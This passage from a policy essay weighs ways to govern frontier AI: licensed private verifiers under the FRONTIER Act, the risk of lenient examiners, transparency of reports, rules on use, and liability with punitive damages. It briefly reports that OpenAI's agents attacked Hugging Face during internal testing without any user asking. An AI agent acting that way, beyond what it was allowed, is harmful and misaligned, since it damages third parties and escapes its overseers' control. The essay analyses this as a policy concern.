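Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also proposes private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, but developers would not have to join. A developer that met a private body's standards would get a certificate that protected it from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball's version needs less compulsion, and a company that dislikes all the private bodies can stay out and face lawsuits without that protection. However, the protection is worth most to a company that expects many lawsuits, and victims of misuse would be unable to sue a developer that could pay them.

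The July bill is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan because it requires the biggest companies to hire a verifier. It gives legal immunity to the verifier rather than the developer. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Following the regulations would be a complete defence. Verifiers may not take the job without immunity, because no small auditing firm could insure itself against a trillion-dollar disaster, but immunity also removes one of an auditor's main reasons to be careful.

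Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, likes the bill because it sets one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. Verifiers can improve their methods as models change, whereas Congress might take years to amend a list of tests. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, reproduces part of an analysis by Public Knowledge, a consumer group. The group wanted binding rules during development, before release and afterwards.

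Private audits may begin before any of these laws pass. Hashim and colleagues report that the Clayton task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Without a licensing law, a developer can choose an auditor that no public body has examined and agree with that auditor on the standard to use.

### Who would check the checkers?

A company that chooses and pays its own examiner can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the highest ratings proved badly wrong. The pressure on examiners to be lenient could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers. If three examiners shared six large clients equally, an examiner that lost one client would lose half its income.

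The July bill has several defences against this. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. A senior person would have to sign each report and certify that it leaves out nothing important. Officials could order an extra assessment to see whether another examiner reproduces the findings, and Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

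Officials must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. This rule is meant to make competition serve the public. It works well for frequent failures, such as jailbreaks that other people discover after launch, but badly for catastrophes, because a lax verifier might approve dangerous models for ten years before one caused a disaster. Officials would need to judge verifiers by smaller warning signs and repeat much of their work.

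That takes staff, and the July text does little to provide them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates an Under Secretary to license verifiers but gives the office no authorised budget or hiring authority, and very little power to charge fees. It argues that using CAISI would have been quicker than setting up a new office. Licensing private verifiers is attractive because government lacks experts, but the office needs experts of its own to tell competent verifiers from those that only seem competent.

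The July bill also omits the whistleblower protections that the Great American AI Act included as a check on both developers and verifiers. Without them, an engineer who saw a company mislead its verifier would have to rely on other laws.

Critics of secret government reviews could fairly ask whether private verifiers would only add more secret reviews. Under the July bill, the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get verifiers' reports from the government. Developers could impose confidentiality rules on the people examining them, and the licensing provisions do not require a verifier to publish the plan that describes its tests.

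But the bill would also make a good deal public. Within 30 days of receiving an assessment, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, explaining any redactions. The federal Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could ask for a review of excessive redactions. Officials would have to write the licensing rules through the usual public procedure, so anyone could read and criticise the drafts. Outsiders would therefore know the rules and at least the outline of the findings, which is more than they know about the August framework.

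The weak point is that the developer decides first what to withhold, and the public has no right to contest that decision. Congress could improve this fairly easily by having the verifier write the public summary. It could also require verifiers to publish their plans without the test questions, so that researchers could compare verifiers' methods.

### Regulating harmful uses

Some people want the government to regulate how AI is used instead of examining models or supervising the companies that build them. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument for this. Whether a model's output is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A scammer can ask for an ordinary business email and add a malicious link later, and no test of the model would reveal that intention. Narayanan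 and Kapoor concluded that defences mostly belong outside the model, for example in email filters.

Rules on use have other advantages. A law against using an unreliable system to diagnose patients covers hospitals whether the model came from OpenAI, a small firm or a Chinese laboratory, and it needs no compute threshold. It also gives officials no control over which models companies may publish. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July bill, notes that both of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals leave room for this approach because states could still regulate deployment.

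The approach is much weaker against the dangers that led to the bills. Breaking into a computer network is already a crime, and a criminal or foreign spy who ignores that law will also ignore a new one against doing it with AI. Rules on use also don't easily cover harm that no user requested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing them, without any customer asking them to. A rule could treat internal testing as a regulated use, but the officials enforcing it would be supervising the developer. The argument for spending money on filters and better-protected networks is stronger, because these help against every model, including those that American regulators can't reach.

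### Relying on liability

Other proposals would let developers release any model they choose and make them pay for the harm it causes. Courts could do this without deciding in advance which models are dangerous, and each developer, which knows its own models best, would decide how much to spend on precautions. Liability also costs a careful company little, whereas licensing delays every company, however careful.

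The difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion:

- expected harm to other people: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- expected cost to the developer: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A developer that cared only about lawsuits would spend up to $100 million to prevent the disaster, even though spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile.

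In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. If $900 million of expected harm would otherwise go uncompensated, and the same carelessness had a one-in-ten chance of causing a small accident first, the punitive damages would need to be $900 million ÷ 0.1, or $9 billion.

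American courts would be unlikely to award that much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. For a small accident that cost its victims $10 million, the limit would be roughly $90 million, or 1 percent of the calculated amount. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would want to inspect the company, so this version of liability also leads to private examiners, but ones who lose money when they are wrong.

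SAFE's liability provisions, which Hashim and colleagues describe as ambitious, could help with ordinary accidents. Under the usual negligence rules, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, even though OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A rule that made developers liable for their models' unintended actions could spare Hugging Face much of that work. Victims would still have to know whom to sue, and without a duty to report incidents, they may find out only if the developer tells them, as OpenAI eventually told Services Australia.
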